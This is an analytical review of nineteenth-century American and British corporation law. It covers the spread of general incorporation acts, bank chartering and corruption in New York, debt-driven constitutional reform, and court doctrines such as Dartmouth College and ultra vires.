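Hilt also coded the terms of all 27 laws as they stood in 1860. The table converts his regional percentages into numbers of laws.

| Term in the law | New England (3 laws) | Mid-Atlantic (4) | Midwest and West (11) | South (9) | All (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Capital ceiling | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| List of permitted industries | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
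| Limit on debts | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Annual report | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Some directors must live in the state | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

Hilt writes that 24% of the laws limited a company's duration, but this looks like a misprint, because his regional figures add up to 20 laws, or 74%. At 74%, time limits were the most common of the three main charter limits in 1860, whereas at 24% they would have been unusual. The average term was 39.5 years. Lists of permitted industries had nearly disappeared, while two in five laws still set a capital ceiling.

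Lamoreaux and Novak, in *Introduction*, explain that legislators who disliked special privilege kept so many restrictions because they feared the rich and well connected would make better use of the corporate form than anyone else, even with access open to all. General incorporation answered the complaint that only favourites got charters, but it did not address what a large company might do once it had one.

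Some amendments tightened the rules. In the 1850s Connecticut and Massachusetts raised their capital ceilings, but Tennessee and Illinois introduced their first ones. Ohio abolished its capital limits in 1852 and made shareholders liable for all debts instead, then restored limited liability two years later. States did not widely remove capital ceilings until later in the century.

Hilt scores each state by adding up its restrictions. Pennsylvania, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee have the strictest laws, with scores of ten, and Iowa and North Carolina have the loosest, with scores of two. Hilt calls the index ad hoc because it gives a rule requiring a president the same weight as a ceiling on capital. The index roughly measures how much a statute regulated, but not how much any rule burdened a business.

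### Easy access without a general law

Five eastern states (Maine, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Delaware and South Carolina) still had no general incorporation law for manufacturers in 1860. But by 1840, the states in Hilt's sample that had no general law before 1860 had granted about 12 special charters per 10,000 residents, compared with about five in the states that adopted one.

Most of these holdouts were small, so a founder could reach the capital easily and probably knew a legislator. Hilt also suggests that small states were under more pressure to grant charters, because investors could put their money into a company in Massachusetts or New York instead. He doubts that existing corporations blocked a general law to keep rivals out, because companies with that much influence would have blocked special charters too.

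Sorting states into "open" and "closed" by the date of their first general incorporation act would label as closed some of the states whose legislatures granted charters most freely.

### Which states adopted

Hilt used a linear probability model to find out what kinds of states passed general laws. The outcome is one if a state adopted a law before 1860 and zero if it did not. The model estimates how much the probability of adoption changes with each state characteristic, holding the others constant. Most of the characteristics date from 1840, before most states had passed a law, so that the laws could not have shaped them.

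In the fullest version, a state on the Atlantic coast was 48 percentage points less likely to adopt than an otherwise similar inland state. Doubling a state's land area was associated with an increase of about 13 points, although the evidence for this is weaker. Population made no clear difference, which fits the idea that distance from the capital made special charters costly. Each additional percentage point of the population working in agriculture was associated with a decrease of five points. Commerce also had a negative association with adoption. Hilt's explanation is that merchants relied on personal credit and may not have wanted many limited-liability borrowers competing for loans. Newspapers per person had a positive association, and slavery had no clear one.

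A larger number of earlier charters predicted fewer adoptions of general incorporation. When Hilt controlled for state size and location, the estimated effect shrank by over a third and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, largely because the states that had granted many charters were also the small coastal ones.

These results come from 29 states, only five of which had not adopted a general incorporation law. All five were on the Atlantic coast, and the model relies on them to estimate the influence of nine characteristics as well as regional differences. If one or two states had behaved differently, the results could have changed a good deal. The finding on agriculture is especially fragile because the two groups had almost identical shares of people in farming, and the association appears only after adjusting for other factors. The yes-or-no outcome also treats Connecticut's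 1837 law and Mississippi's 1857 law as the same event. The results are a reasonably good description of the states that had not adopted, but weak evidence about why they had not.

### Competition as a tipping process

In *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, a Mercatus Center working paper, Cohn (2010) proposes that states pushed one another into general incorporation. In the model, legislators profit from handing out special charters and give up that power only when they would lose more by keeping it. The financial panic of 1837 and the state debt crisis that followed turned voters against special charters in the worst-hit states, which were the first to adopt general incorporation. Firms in neighbouring states could then threaten to cross the border for an easier charter. Each state that switched increased the pressure on its neighbours, until none had a reason to hold out.

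Cohn tests this with a hazard model, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet adopted is to do so in a given year, using data on 44 states from 1840 to 1915. In the first tests, states with larger debts in 1841 tended to adopt sooner, an effect that faded by about 1860. In the later tests, a state with at least one neighbour that had adopted was about six times as likely to adopt in a given year as one with none. States with more manufacturing establishments also adopted sooner, but the number of establishments in neighbouring states made no clear difference. Cohn concludes that legislators cared more about keeping their own states' firms than about attracting firms from elsewhere.

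The dates undermine this conclusion. Cohn mostly uses the year in which a state's constitution first required general incorporation, which was often long after founders could register a company. The paper dates general incorporation in New York to 1846 instead of 1811, in Georgia to 1877 instead of 1847, and in Vermont to 1913 instead of 1851. If firms were threatening to move to wherever they could register, the earlier dates are the relevant ones. Hilt's chronology also contradicts Cohn's claims that no state had general incorporation before the panic and that no state that adopted it ever went back.

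Another difficulty is that 19 of the 44 states adopted the provision when they joined the Union. These 19 had no established system of special charters to defend, and they could copy the newest constitutions. Neighbouring states also tend to share economic troubles and political ideas, so they may act at about the same time without competing. Cohn adjusts for four broad regions, which removes only part of this problem.

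Cohn's estimates are hard to reconcile with a cascade that ran until 1913. In them, the influence of a first adopting neighbour shrinks by about 9% a year. At that rate a sixfold effect disappears within two decades and then reverses, yet 31 of the 44 states adopted after 1860. The effect of debt, which is supposed to start the cascade, also becomes indistinguishable from zero once the model includes neighbours. The paper shows that constitutional provisions clustered among neighbouring states, but it gives much less evidence that firms threatening to leave caused the clustering.

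### Did the laws change business?

None of these studies measures whether charter limits made companies fewer, smaller or slower to grow. At the end of the 2015 working paper, Hilt asks whether a restrictive general act "actually" mattered in this sense and leaves the question to future research. In The Panorama's *States, Not Nation* (2021), historians who had studied Indiana's constitutional revision say their work "just scratches the surface" of how general laws affected the economy.

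Comparing a state's incorporations before and after its general law is not enough to show whether the law increased them. Evans found that incorporations rose and fell in long waves, one of which ran from 1843 to 1861. That wave began three years before Ohio and New Jersey started the main run of general laws, so anyone making a simple comparison would credit the laws with a boom that was already under way. Counting special acts can produce the opposite error, because the count falls when founders switch to registration, even if more companies are forming.

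Comparisons between states have a different bias. Hilt warns that they probably understate how effective general laws were, because the states without them gave out special charters so freely.

Hilt (2014), in *Corporate Governance and the Development of Manufacturing Enterprises in Nineteenth-Century Massachusetts*, found that among Massachusetts manufacturers in 1875, incorporation was more common in industries with larger firms. Among industries with firms of similar size, it was more common where production took place in factories instead of artisans' shops. This pattern could have arisen because the corporate form helped factories grow or because people who needed a factory chose to incorporate.

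Hannah reports that by 1910 California had more corporations per person than any other American state, even though it imposed proportional liability on shareholders. A strict rule therefore does not necessarily keep founders away, though California might have had even more corporations without it.

The best estimate of how corporate law affects business formation comes from a much later reform. In *The Direct Effect of Corporate Law on Entrepreneurship*, Guzman studied states that adopted the Model Business Corporation Act, a standard modern statute. States tended to adopt it after an economic boom, which would normally exaggerate the law's effect. Guzman therefore used the arrival of firms from other states to separate local business conditions from the effect of the new law. Adoption raised the formation of local corporations by 26% a year. About 40% of the additional corporations would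 have existed anyway in another legal form, leaving an increase of roughly 16% in new firms. States that adopted only part of the act saw no benefit.

Guzman's result makes it plausible that nineteenth-century corporation laws affected how many firms people started, but it provides no estimate of how large that effect was. The method would also be hard to apply before 1860 because it depends on companies moving freely into other states, and a corporation then could not easily do business in a state that had not chartered it.

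## Why legislatures gave up special charters

Legislators gained from granting charters one at a time because they could favour supporters and refuse opponents. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020), in *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, argue that American politicians therefore gave up special acts only under very unusual circumstances. Legislators had the strongest reason to keep special charters in banking, because where they kept banks scarce, bank shares usually sold for well above face value and the banks' owners got priority for loans.

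### Buying a bank charter in New York

In 1812 a group of Federalists asked the New York legislature to charter the Bank of America in New York City. They proposed a capital of $6 million, six times that of the city's largest bank. Republicans dominated the legislature, so the petitioners hired two prominent Republicans, David Thomas and Solomon Southwick, as lobbyists, and later added several more. Bodenhorn (2006), in *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*, describes what followed. In March Governor Daniel Tompkins suspended the legislature for sixty days and accused five of its members of taking bribes from the bank's agents. Prosecutors indicted several agents, and one of them, a former clergyman, eventually went to state prison. Thomas and Southwick also stood trial, but both were acquitted after the main witnesses, a state senator and the speaker of the Assembly,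 refused to testify. Soon after the legislature reconvened, both houses approved the charter.

Promoters more often paid legislators in promised shares than in cash. The shares were worth nothing unless the charter passed, so the promoter risked little and the legislator had a reason to push the bill through. Some legislators did not consider these promises bribes. State law barred members from voting on a charter they had a financial interest in, but a member could accept the shares, abstain and still influence his colleagues.

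New York first tried to solve the problem by making charters harder to get. Its constitution of 1821 required two thirds of both houses to approve any new bank. Supporters expected only deserving applicants to succeed, while critics said promoters would just have more legislators to win over. The legislature chartered only 12 banks between 1821 and 1828, and none in four of those years.

By then Martin Van Buren, the future president, had organised his faction of the state's Republicans, later Democrats, into a disciplined party machine that opponents called the Albany Regency. In 1829 the Regency passed the Safety Fund Act, which made new and renewed banks contribute to a common fund for the creditors of any that failed. The Act reassured cautious legislators, who began to approve more charters, but still far fewer than people wanted. From 1830 to 1837 the Assembly received 535 petitions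 for banks, and the legislature passed 53 chartering acts.

The Jefferson County Bank of Watertown shows who benefited. When it offered its 12,000 shares in 1836, about 500 people subscribed within two days. Nine commissioners, five of them Regency supporters, decided who would get the shares. Each commissioner took 250, the legal maximum, and seven other men took 7,695 between them using proxies and powers of attorney. Sixteen people had more than four fifths of the bank, despite the limit on individual holdings. The state's own bank commissioners, whom the Regency had appointed, reported these details and suggested that the case was typical.

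In 1837 the legislature ordered that shares in any new bank be sold at public auction, and it limited each buyer to five shares on the first day. It never chartered another bank, so nobody used the procedure.

### The free banking law of 1838

A financial panic in 1837 cost the Regency its majority in that autumn's elections, which the opposition Whigs won. A state senate committee then called the chartering system "utterly at war with equal rights and free government". In April 1838 New York passed the Free Banking Act, which let anyone who met its conditions open a bank. To protect the public, the act required each bank to back all its notes with approved securities. Governor William Marcy, a Regency man, signed it reluctantly.

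Older histories attribute the act to Jacksonian hostility to privilege and a misguided attempt to end the panic by creating more money. Bodenhorn objects that its main ideas were at least ten years old. The original Safety Fund proposal of 1828 included free entry, but Van Buren had that provision removed because his party would have lost a source of patronage.

In Bodenhorn's account, the opposition grew stronger partly by accident. In 1826 a stonemason named William Morgan disappeared after threatening to publish the secrets of the Freemasons. Investigators implicated prominent Masons with ties to the Regency, and sheriffs at first refused to arrest them. The scandal led to the Anti-Masonic Party, which soon attacked privilege of every kind. The party did well in prosperous western districts whose merchants wanted banks, at a time when two thirds of New York's counties had none.

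This convincingly explains where the idea came from, but the panic still determined when the law changed, because it removed the party that had blocked free entry. The Regency had also begun to meet some of the western demand. Only 27% of counties lacked a bank by 1837, before the law changed, and 5% by 1857.

Massachusetts opened banking without a comparable scandal. Lamoreaux and Wallis trace the change to 1812, when two closely matched parties were trading control of the state. Republicans had threatened to let the Federalists' bank charters expire, then lost the lower house and the governorship while keeping the senate. The parties settled on giving every bank the same terms, including an annual tax of 0.5% on its paid-in capital. By 1830 that tax supplied 61% of the state's revenue, so legislators had a good reason to approve more banks. An 1829 act gave every existing bank any new privilege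 granted to one of them. Massachusetts kept passing special acts, but they no longer favored particular banks. Almost no bank used the general banking law that the state adopted in 1851.

### The debt crisis

Free banking spread slowly. Michigan had passed a version in 1837 and quickly withdrawn it, Georgia followed New York in 1838, and no other state acted until 1849. In most states, broader charter reform began with a crisis in public finance.

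State debts rose from about $80 million in 1830 to $198 million in 1841, mainly to pay for canals, railroads and banks. States authorised more new borrowing in 1838, the year after the panic, than in any other year of the decade. Bond markets seized up in 1839, and by mid-1842 eight states and the Territory of Florida had defaulted.

*Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption* (Wallis 2005) explains how bad debts led to new rules for corporations. A canal helped only the districts along its route, but ordinary taxes to build it fell on the whole state, so most districts had reason to vote against it. Legislators therefore looked for ways to build without raising taxes, which Wallis calls "taxless finance". A state could borrow and hope that tolls or dividends would cover the interest. It could also sell privileges. New Jersey promised the Camden and Amboy Railroad that it would charter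 no parallel line between New York and Philadelphia, in return for a guaranteed payment of at least $30,000 a year. Mississippi combined borrowing with chartering in 1838, when it lent the Union Bank $5 million in state bonds on condition that the bank pay the interest. The state later repudiated the debt.

Wallis sets out the calculation for a district that would get no canal. Let *C* be the project's cost, *M* the profit the state would make if it succeeded, and *s* the probability of success. A district that pays a share *t* of state taxes expects to save *t* × *M* × *s* and to lose *t* × *C* × (1 − *s*). The tax share cancels out, so the district gains on average if:

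*M* × *s* > *C* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a canal costs $10 million. If voters think it is 90% likely to succeed, they will support it for a possible profit of just over $1.1 million. If they think the chance is 50%, the profit must exceed $10 million. Because nobody's taxes went up at the start, voters had little reason to question an optimistic forecast.

Indiana authorised $10 million in bonds in 1836, when its annual budget was about $50,000, and defaulted in January 1841. Judge David Kilgore, who had voted for the scheme as a legislator, argued at the state's constitutional convention of 1850 that being forced to levy a tax first "would have brought the people to their right senses". Delegates from both parties mostly blamed the way the legislature worked rather than the individuals who had run it.

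### What the new constitutions required

The constitutions of the 1840s and early 1850s usually required legislatures to provide a tax, and often to win a referendum, before borrowing large sums. Many also required corporations to form under general laws. Evans dates the first such requirement to Louisiana in 1845. Iowa and New York followed in 1846, Illinois and Wisconsin in 1848, California in 1849, Michigan in 1850, and Maryland, Ohio and Indiana in 1851. Pennsylvania adopted the requirement in 1873, New Jersey in 1875 (well before its laws began to attract companies from other states), Delaware in 1897 and Vermont in 1913. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Rhode Island never did.

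Ohio's clause was among the strictest: "The General Assembly shall pass no special act conferring corporate powers." Wisconsin and Maryland allowed special acts for municipal purposes, and for any corporation whose object, in the legislature's judgment, could not be "attained under general laws". Legislatures could therefore decide for themselves when the second exception applied, but Lamoreaux and Wallis find that most charters granted under such exceptions had a technical justification. For example, a railroad needed the power to take land along a particular route, and a bank might need a different amount of capital than the general law prescribed.

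Many conventions treated banks separately. Louisiana's and Iowa's first provisions banned new banks, and California allowed only banks that did not issue notes. Illinois, Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin required voters to approve any general banking law.

Indiana went furthest in restricting special laws. In the year before its new constitution took effect, the legislature passed 550 acts. About half were for particular local governments, and nearly 40% were for named people or organisations. The convention voted 91 to 16 to forbid special laws on many subjects, including divorces, name changes and the sale of children's property. It also required laws in general to apply uniformly throughout the state. Most other states eventually adopted similar rules.

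In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that prohibiting special charters mattered more than passing a general law. As long as a legislature could grant special charters, it could offer its friends better terms than everyone else. Pennsylvania passed a general law for manufacturers in 1849, and fewer than a dozen companies used it in the next five years. In 1855 alone, the legislature passed 196 acts chartering business corporations or amending their charters.

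### Testing the explanations

Combining Wallis's list of defaults with Evans's dates gives a rough test of the fiscal explanation. Of the eight states in default in 1842, five (Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maryland and Michigan) required general incorporation by the end of 1851. Among the other 18 states, only New York and Ohio did so, and both had narrowly avoided default. This is strong evidence that the debt crisis affected the timing of the constitutional changes. Default alone was not enough, since Arkansas, Pennsylvania and Mississippi also defaulted but did not require general incorporation until 1868, 1873 and 1890, respectively. The crisis also cannot explain New York's 1811 manufacturing act, Connecticut's 1837 law or New York's free banking, which all came before the first default.

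The link between debt and incorporation is also weaker than Wallis claims. Existing states adopted twelve new constitutions between 1842 and 1852, two of them in Louisiana, and Wallis says all but Virginia's both restricted debt and required general incorporation. But his appendix lists no provision on corporations for Kentucky. Evans dates Kentucky's requirement to 1891 and New Jersey's to 1875, and finds none in Rhode Island. On Evans's dates, at most eight of the twelve constitutions contained both reforms.

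Demands for equal access are harder to test as a cause because they appeared almost everywhere. In 1837 a reform convention at Utica, New York, called for an end to all chartering by legislatures. The Loco-Focos, a breakaway group of New York City Democrats made up mostly of tradesmen and small entrepreneurs, wanted equal access to credit. Wallis finds that the most Democratic states did not move first, which counts against the idea that the Democratic version of this argument drove the constitutional changes. Only two of eight solidly Democratic states adopted new constitutions or relevant amendments, compared with five of eleven solidly Whig states and five of six where the parties were evenly matched.

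Some of those changes did not concern corporations, however. According to Evans's dates, two of eight Democratic states, two of eleven Whig states and three of six competitive states required general incorporation by 1851. On this narrower count, the Whig lead over the Democrats disappears, and the competitive states' lead rests on very few cases. Equal access gave both parties a popular argument for reform, but the comparison does not show that either party was responsible for the reform.

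Anger at corruption had long led to remedies other than general incorporation. After the bribery of the 1810s, New York raised the number of legislative votes needed to charter a bank, which made each charter scarcer and probably more valuable. Parties that complained about favouritism also practised it once in office. Van Buren helped lead President Jackson's attack on the Second Bank of the United States as a privileged monopoly while his own political machine was handing out bank charters in New York. Corruption helped discredit special charters, but politicians opened access to incorporation only after an election defeat, a fiscal crisis or close party competition had changed what they stood to gain.

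Business demand explains why legislatures were pressed to grant more charters, but not why they stopped granting them individually. Massachusetts met much of the demand for banks with special acts. Pennsylvania manufacturers could already incorporate under a general law, but still preferred to ask the legislature for a charter with better terms. The unsuccessful petitioners Bodenhorn studied show strong unmet demand in New York, where one party controlled the supply of charters, but petitioners were not in the same position in every state.

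Legislative workload was a real problem. Pennsylvania's legislature passed 250 acts in its 1831–32 session, of which Lamoreaux and Wallis consider at most about twenty to have been general. Workload probably explains New York's early general laws for churches, schools and charities, because requests from these organisations took up time and offered politicians little in return. It is a less persuasive explanation for general laws for businesses, whose charters were among the most useful favours a legislator could give. Many states shortened their sessions or held them less often after banning special laws, but saving time could have been a result of the reform rather than its purpose.

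### How long special charters survived

Hamill (1999), in *From Special Privilege to General Utility*, searched the annual laws of the states that still permitted special charters and found 19,998 granted between 1875 and 1996, including those for towns and other public bodies. Lamoreaux and Wallis draw on the same research to count 8,075 charters for organisations other than public bodies, mostly transport and communication companies, banks and insurers. Only 2,189 of these were for other kinds of organisation, or about 75 a year across the country.

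The legal historian Willard Hurst thought that special charters disappeared after about 1875, but Hamill dates the real decline to around 1904. Evans's view that the main period of special chartering ended in 1875 can still be right, because most businesses could already register by then and 75 special charters a year were few. But large railroads and banks could still seek their own terms long after small manufacturers no longer needed to.

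Hamill attributes the delay mainly to the states' control of corporate law. Each state decided for itself when to prohibit special charters, and many allowed them alongside general incorporation for decades, some for more than fifty years. Special charters also remained one way for states to regulate banks and transport companies, until federal regulation replaced much of that state regulation in the early twentieth century.

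### Britain, from the Bubble Act to registration

In *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023) argue that each rich democracy adopted impersonal legal rules in its own way. Britain reached general incorporation without defaulting or adopting a new constitution.

The Bubble Act of June 1720, as it was later called, prohibited businesses from acting as corporations, or issuing freely transferable shares, without authority from Parliament or the Crown. Parliament passed it while South Sea Company shares were still rising, before the crash. The company stood to gain because the act suppressed smaller schemes competing with it for investors' money. The act also authorised two new insurance corporations, which had promised large payments to the Crown. Ordinary partnerships remained legal. After a case in the early 1720s, prosecutors rarely used the act until 1808.

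Lawyers used the Bubble Act's exemption for partnerships to build large companies without charters. A deed of settlement placed the company's property with trustees, appointed directors, and set out how members could sell their shares. Many deeds restricted sales, for instance by requiring the directors' consent, so that the shares would not count as freely transferable.

Members of these companies were still personally liable to any creditor who had not agreed otherwise. A lawsuit by or against the company might also have to name every member, which was close to impossible when there were hundreds of them and the shares kept changing hands. Some companies, though designed to avoid Parliament, petitioned it for a private act that let them sue through an officer.

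Promoters launched hundreds of companies in the boom of 1824 and 1825, and judges again began to treat some unincorporated companies as illegal. Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825. The repeal removed the statutory ban but gave unincorporated companies no new powers. Some judges still doubted that such companies were lawful at common law. Acts of 1834 and 1837 let the Crown grant selected corporate privileges without full incorporation, but promoters still had to apply case by case.

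The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 ended that requirement for most businesses. A parliamentary committee chaired by William Gladstone had investigated fraudulent companies and recommended that companies publicly disclose who ran them and file their accounts. Under the Act, new partnerships with more than 25 members or freely transferable shares had to register, and registration made them corporations. Parliament opened incorporation partly to supervise businesses already operating without it. Shareholders remained liable for the company's debts if its assets ran out, and railways still needed their own acts to take land.

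The argument then turned to limited liability. John Stuart Mill told a parliamentary committee in 1850 that it would help working people pool their savings in businesses that only the rich could otherwise afford to start. Christian Socialists wanted it for workers' cooperatives. Free traders argued that the state had no reason to forbid a bargain between a limited company and a creditor who knew the terms.

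Opponents, including the economist J. R. McCulloch and many established merchants, replied that people who kept the profits of a business should also pay its debts. They expected limited liability to encourage reckless speculation with creditors' money, and they doubted that sound businesses were short of capital. Most members of a royal commission opposed a change in 1854, but Parliament adopted limited liability the next year.

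| | 1844 act | 1855 act | 1856 act | 1862 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' liability | Unlimited | Limited, if the company met the conditions | Limited or unlimited, as founders chose | Limited or unlimited, as founders chose |
| Fewest members | Aimed at companies with more than 25 | 25 for limited liability | 7 | 7 |
| Minimum share price and payment | None | £10 a share, with a fifth paid | None | None |
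| Compulsory audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Banks | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Insurers | Included | Excluded | Excluded | Included |

The safeguards of 1855 lasted less than a year. Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the 1856 act, argued that Parliament should not obstruct ninety-nine good schemes in order to stop one bad one, and that courts could deal with fraud when it occurred. His act let seven people form a limited company by signing and registering a short memorandum of association, and it moved the rules on accounts and audit into a model set that companies could reject. Creditors would have to protect themselves, with the word "Limited" in the company's name as a warning.

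The Companies Act of 1862 combined this system with separate legislation on banks and extended it to insurers. It set no general cap on capital and no compulsory limit on duration. Founders now wrote the purpose clause themselves, but the memorandum still had to state the company's objects, and the members could not later change them.

### More corporations from the opponents of privilege

Many campaigners against corporate privilege supported general incorporation, which greatly increased the number of corporations. Wallis reports that New York had 95 banks at the start of 1837 and gained 93 more under its free banking law. By 1920 the United States had 314,000 corporations, about fourteen times the number of special business charters that Sylla and Wright counted for the seven decades to 1860. Population growth and industrialisation account for much of that increase, but legislatures could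 hardly have approved so many companies one at a time.

Most reformers objected to charters being exclusive, and general incorporation met that objection by opening the privilege to anyone. Supporters of free banking also expected many small banks to have less political influence than a few large ones, and to do less damage when they failed. Their hopes about size seemed reasonable at first. The average free bank's capital fell from $263,000 in 1840 to $176,000 in 1850, while that of New York's older chartered banks stayed at about $375,000.

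Lamoreaux and Wallis credit the general laws with extending incorporation to an enormous number of small and medium-sized firms, but find that the laws did not stop railroads and other large businesses from gaining market power. Most states responded with commissions to limit railroad rates and with antitrust laws. These measures applied to whole classes of business, whereas special charters had set terms that each company negotiated with the legislature.

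Voters also lost some control over individual companies. Bodenhorn notes that New Yorkers had won a greater say in politics shortly before their legislature gave up much of its power to decide which businesses could incorporate. Lobbying continued, but businesspeople who had once sought private bills for their own companies now had a shared interest in the general laws, and began to organise and spend money together to influence them.

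## How courts enforced the limits

A charter limit restrained a company only if someone could go to court to enforce it and win an order with real consequences. Court enforcement became more important under general incorporation, because legislatures no longer negotiated with companies individually and so had fewer occasions to check on them.

### Changing a charter after granting it

In 1769 George III incorporated twelve trustees of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and gave them the right to choose their successors. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) traces the dispute that followed. The trustees removed the college's president, John Wheelock, in 1815. By Dartmouth College's own account, Wheelock then persuaded the governor to seek a new charter that would put the college under the legislature. In 1816 the legislature enlarged the board, let the governor and his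 council fill the new seats, and renamed the college Dartmouth University. William Woodward, the treasurer, sided with the university and kept the college's records and seal. The old trustees sued him and lost in the state courts.

Dartmouth's trustees won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), and the college stayed private. The Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts, and Chief Justice John Marshall held that a charter was a contract. Donors had promised money if the Crown would incorporate the college, and they gave it because the Crown did so. Marshall found "every ingredient of a complete and legitimate contract" in this exchange.

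The ruling also covered business corporations, but it changed less for them than its fame suggests. Campbell, in *Law and Experience in the Early Republic* (1973), found that legislatures usually respected the rights in business charters between 1780 and 1819. Legislatures treated colleges worse, attacking or seriously threatening seven of them between the late colonial period and 1819. After the decision, however, a legislature that had left a limit out of a company's charter could not add it without the company's consent.

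Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with the result, pointed out that a legislature wanting the power to amend a charter had to reserve it in the grant. According to *Dissenting Stockholders and Amendments to Corporate Charters* (1927), a few early charters already contained such a clause, but reserved powers became common only because of the Dartmouth case. Many states put the reservation into a general statute or the constitution so that it covered every later charter, and some constitutions prohibited unamendable charters. By the 1920s almost no unamendable charters remained.

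Courts also treated a charter as a contract among the shareholders. Without a reserved power to amend the charter, a single shareholder could usually block a fundamental change, even if the legislature and all the other shareholders wanted it. An old purpose clause could therefore restrain a company's majority after the state had lost interest in the clause. Judges made exceptions for minor changes, such as a new name or a slightly different railroad route. *Dissenting Stockholders and Amendments to Corporate Charters* defends these exceptions partly because a dissenter might be holding out for an extravagant price for his shares.

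A state that had reserved the power to repeal a charter could end a company's business. In 1872 Massachusetts repealed the charter of the Marginal Freight Company, which ran a railroad through the streets of Boston, and let a new company take over its tracks in return for compensation. A shareholder sued, and in *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882) the Supreme Court upheld the repeal because an 1831 statute had reserved the power. The old company's owners kept their claim to its property but lost the right to use the streets. Reserved powers were probably the strongest legal tool the states had, but using one required a majority in the legislature, where the company could lobby against it.

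### Reading grants narrowly

The Charles River Bridge case raised the opposite problem of how far a company could claim rights that its charter did not mention. In 1828 Massachusetts let another company build the Warren Bridge, which reached Boston about 800 feet from the Charles River Bridge and became free after a few years. Travellers stopped using the older bridge, so its owners' right to collect tolls until 1856 became worthless. The owners argued that their charter implied a promise by the state not to authorise a competitor that would ruin them.

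In 1837 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that courts must read public grants strictly, and that a company gains no rights by implication. The charter did not mention competition, so the state had promised nothing about it. Taney feared that under a looser rule, old turnpike companies would start "awaking from their sleep" to demand compensation from the railroads and canals that had replaced them, putting millions of dollars of investment at risk.

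Companies could still bargain for explicit protection. In the 1860s the Court enforced a clause that barred any other bridge within two miles of one at Binghamton, New York. Together, the Dartmouth and Charles River decisions made a charter's wording decisive. Under Dartmouth, a state could not withdraw rights it had granted unless it had reserved the power to do so. Charles River limited companies to the rights their charters stated, which also supported the *ultra vires* doctrine on acts beyond a company's powers.

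### Contracts beyond a company's powers

The leading British case concerned the Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company, which was registered under the Companies Act of 1862. Its memorandum allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and equipment, and to carry on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". The directors bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build the line. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

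In *Ashbury Railway Carriage v. Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that the contract was void because building a railway was not among the company's objects. The Lords read "general contractors" as covering only contracts connected with mechanical engineering. They also held that the shareholders could not have made the contract valid, even by unanimous approval, because the company had never had the power to make it. Enforcing the purpose clause benefited the company that had breached it, because Riche lost his claim for damages.

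An American case from 1891 follows the same pattern on a larger scale. In 1870 the Central Transportation Company of Pennsylvania leased its sleeping cars to the Pullman company for 99 years at $264,000 a year. Pullman used the cars for well over a decade, stopped paying the agreed rent, and argued that Central had lacked the power to grant the lease. The Supreme Court agreed in *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* It held that a company chartered to carry passengers could not hand its whole business to another firm and leave itself unable to serve the public. An 1870 Pennsylvania act allowed the company to make leasing contracts, but the Court read it narrowly.

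Central Transportation then sued for the value of the property it had handed over. It won over $4 million in a lower court, but in 1898 the Supreme Court cut the award to less than $1 million before interest. American courts often softened the doctrine by making a company pay for what it had received, as here, or by enforcing a contract that one side had fully performed. English courts were stricter. Both cases show that the doctrine was an awkward way to enforce limits, because a party could accept a forbidden contract while it was profitable and disown it afterwards.

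Outsiders were supposed to protect themselves by reading a company's registered documents, and English courts treated them as knowing the contents even if they had not read them. *Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd* (1953) shows how harsh this could be. A company registered to make dresses had switched to making veneered panels, and then failed. A supplier had delivered coke, a fuel that could equally have heated a dress factory. But the company had ordered it on notepaper describing its business as panel making, so the court held that the supplier should have known the fuel was for an unauthorised business. The coke supplier, the builder of the factory and the veneer supplier were all unable to claim payment.

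The people with the most reason to object to a company's expansion often had no legal right to do so. Ellerman, who leased the city wharves in New Orleans, complained that a railroad was running a competing wharf in breach of its charter. The Supreme Court held in 1881 that the competition had not violated his legal rights and that the decision to enforce the charter belonged to the state. A rival would have watched the railroad closely and paid for the lawsuit, but the law left enforcement to officials who might not notice a breach or care about it.

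### Clauses that covered everything

After *Ashbury*, lawyers wrote very long purpose clauses for the companies they registered. The clause for the Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates had about thirty paragraphs. One covered rubber plantations, another let the company deal in the shares of other companies, and the last declared that each paragraph was independent of the others. The company agreed to take shares in an oil and asphalt business in Cuba. Both companies failed, and the rubber company's liquidator argued that it owed nothing on the shares because buying them had been beyond its powers.

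In *Cotman v. Brougham* (1918) the House of Lords rejected his argument. It held that the clause permitted the purchase and that the courts had to apply the memorandum as written once the registrar had accepted it. The judges disliked the result, and Lord Wrenbury complained that such drafting buried a company's real object under a mass of words. But the decision protected the other company's creditors, who would have lost money under a stricter reading. By 1966 the Court of Appeal would enforce a clause that let a company carry on any business its directors thought it could usefully combine with its existing ones.

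American courts sometimes refused to accept the purposes founders had written for their companies. The Chicago Gas Trust Company registered in Illinois in 1887 with two stated purposes, to run gasworks and to buy shares in other gas companies. It bought control of Chicago's four main gas suppliers. In *People ex rel. Peabody v. Chicago Gas Trust Co.* (1889), the Illinois Supreme Court held that buying up competitors was not a lawful purpose and that everything the company had done towards it was void. The owners moved the shares to a trust company in Philadelphia, and in 1897 the Illinois legislature made it legal for gas companies to merge.

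Broad purpose clauses removed most of the ultra vires doctrine's value as a limit on companies, but a carelessly drafted clause could still hurt a supplier. Legislators eventually protected suppliers. In Britain, the European Communities Act 1972 began to protect people who dealt with a company in good faith, and since 2009 a company's objects have been unrestricted unless its articles restrict them. Most American states let founders choose "any lawful business" as the company's purpose. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many state laws draw on, limits who may argue that a company exceeded its powers.

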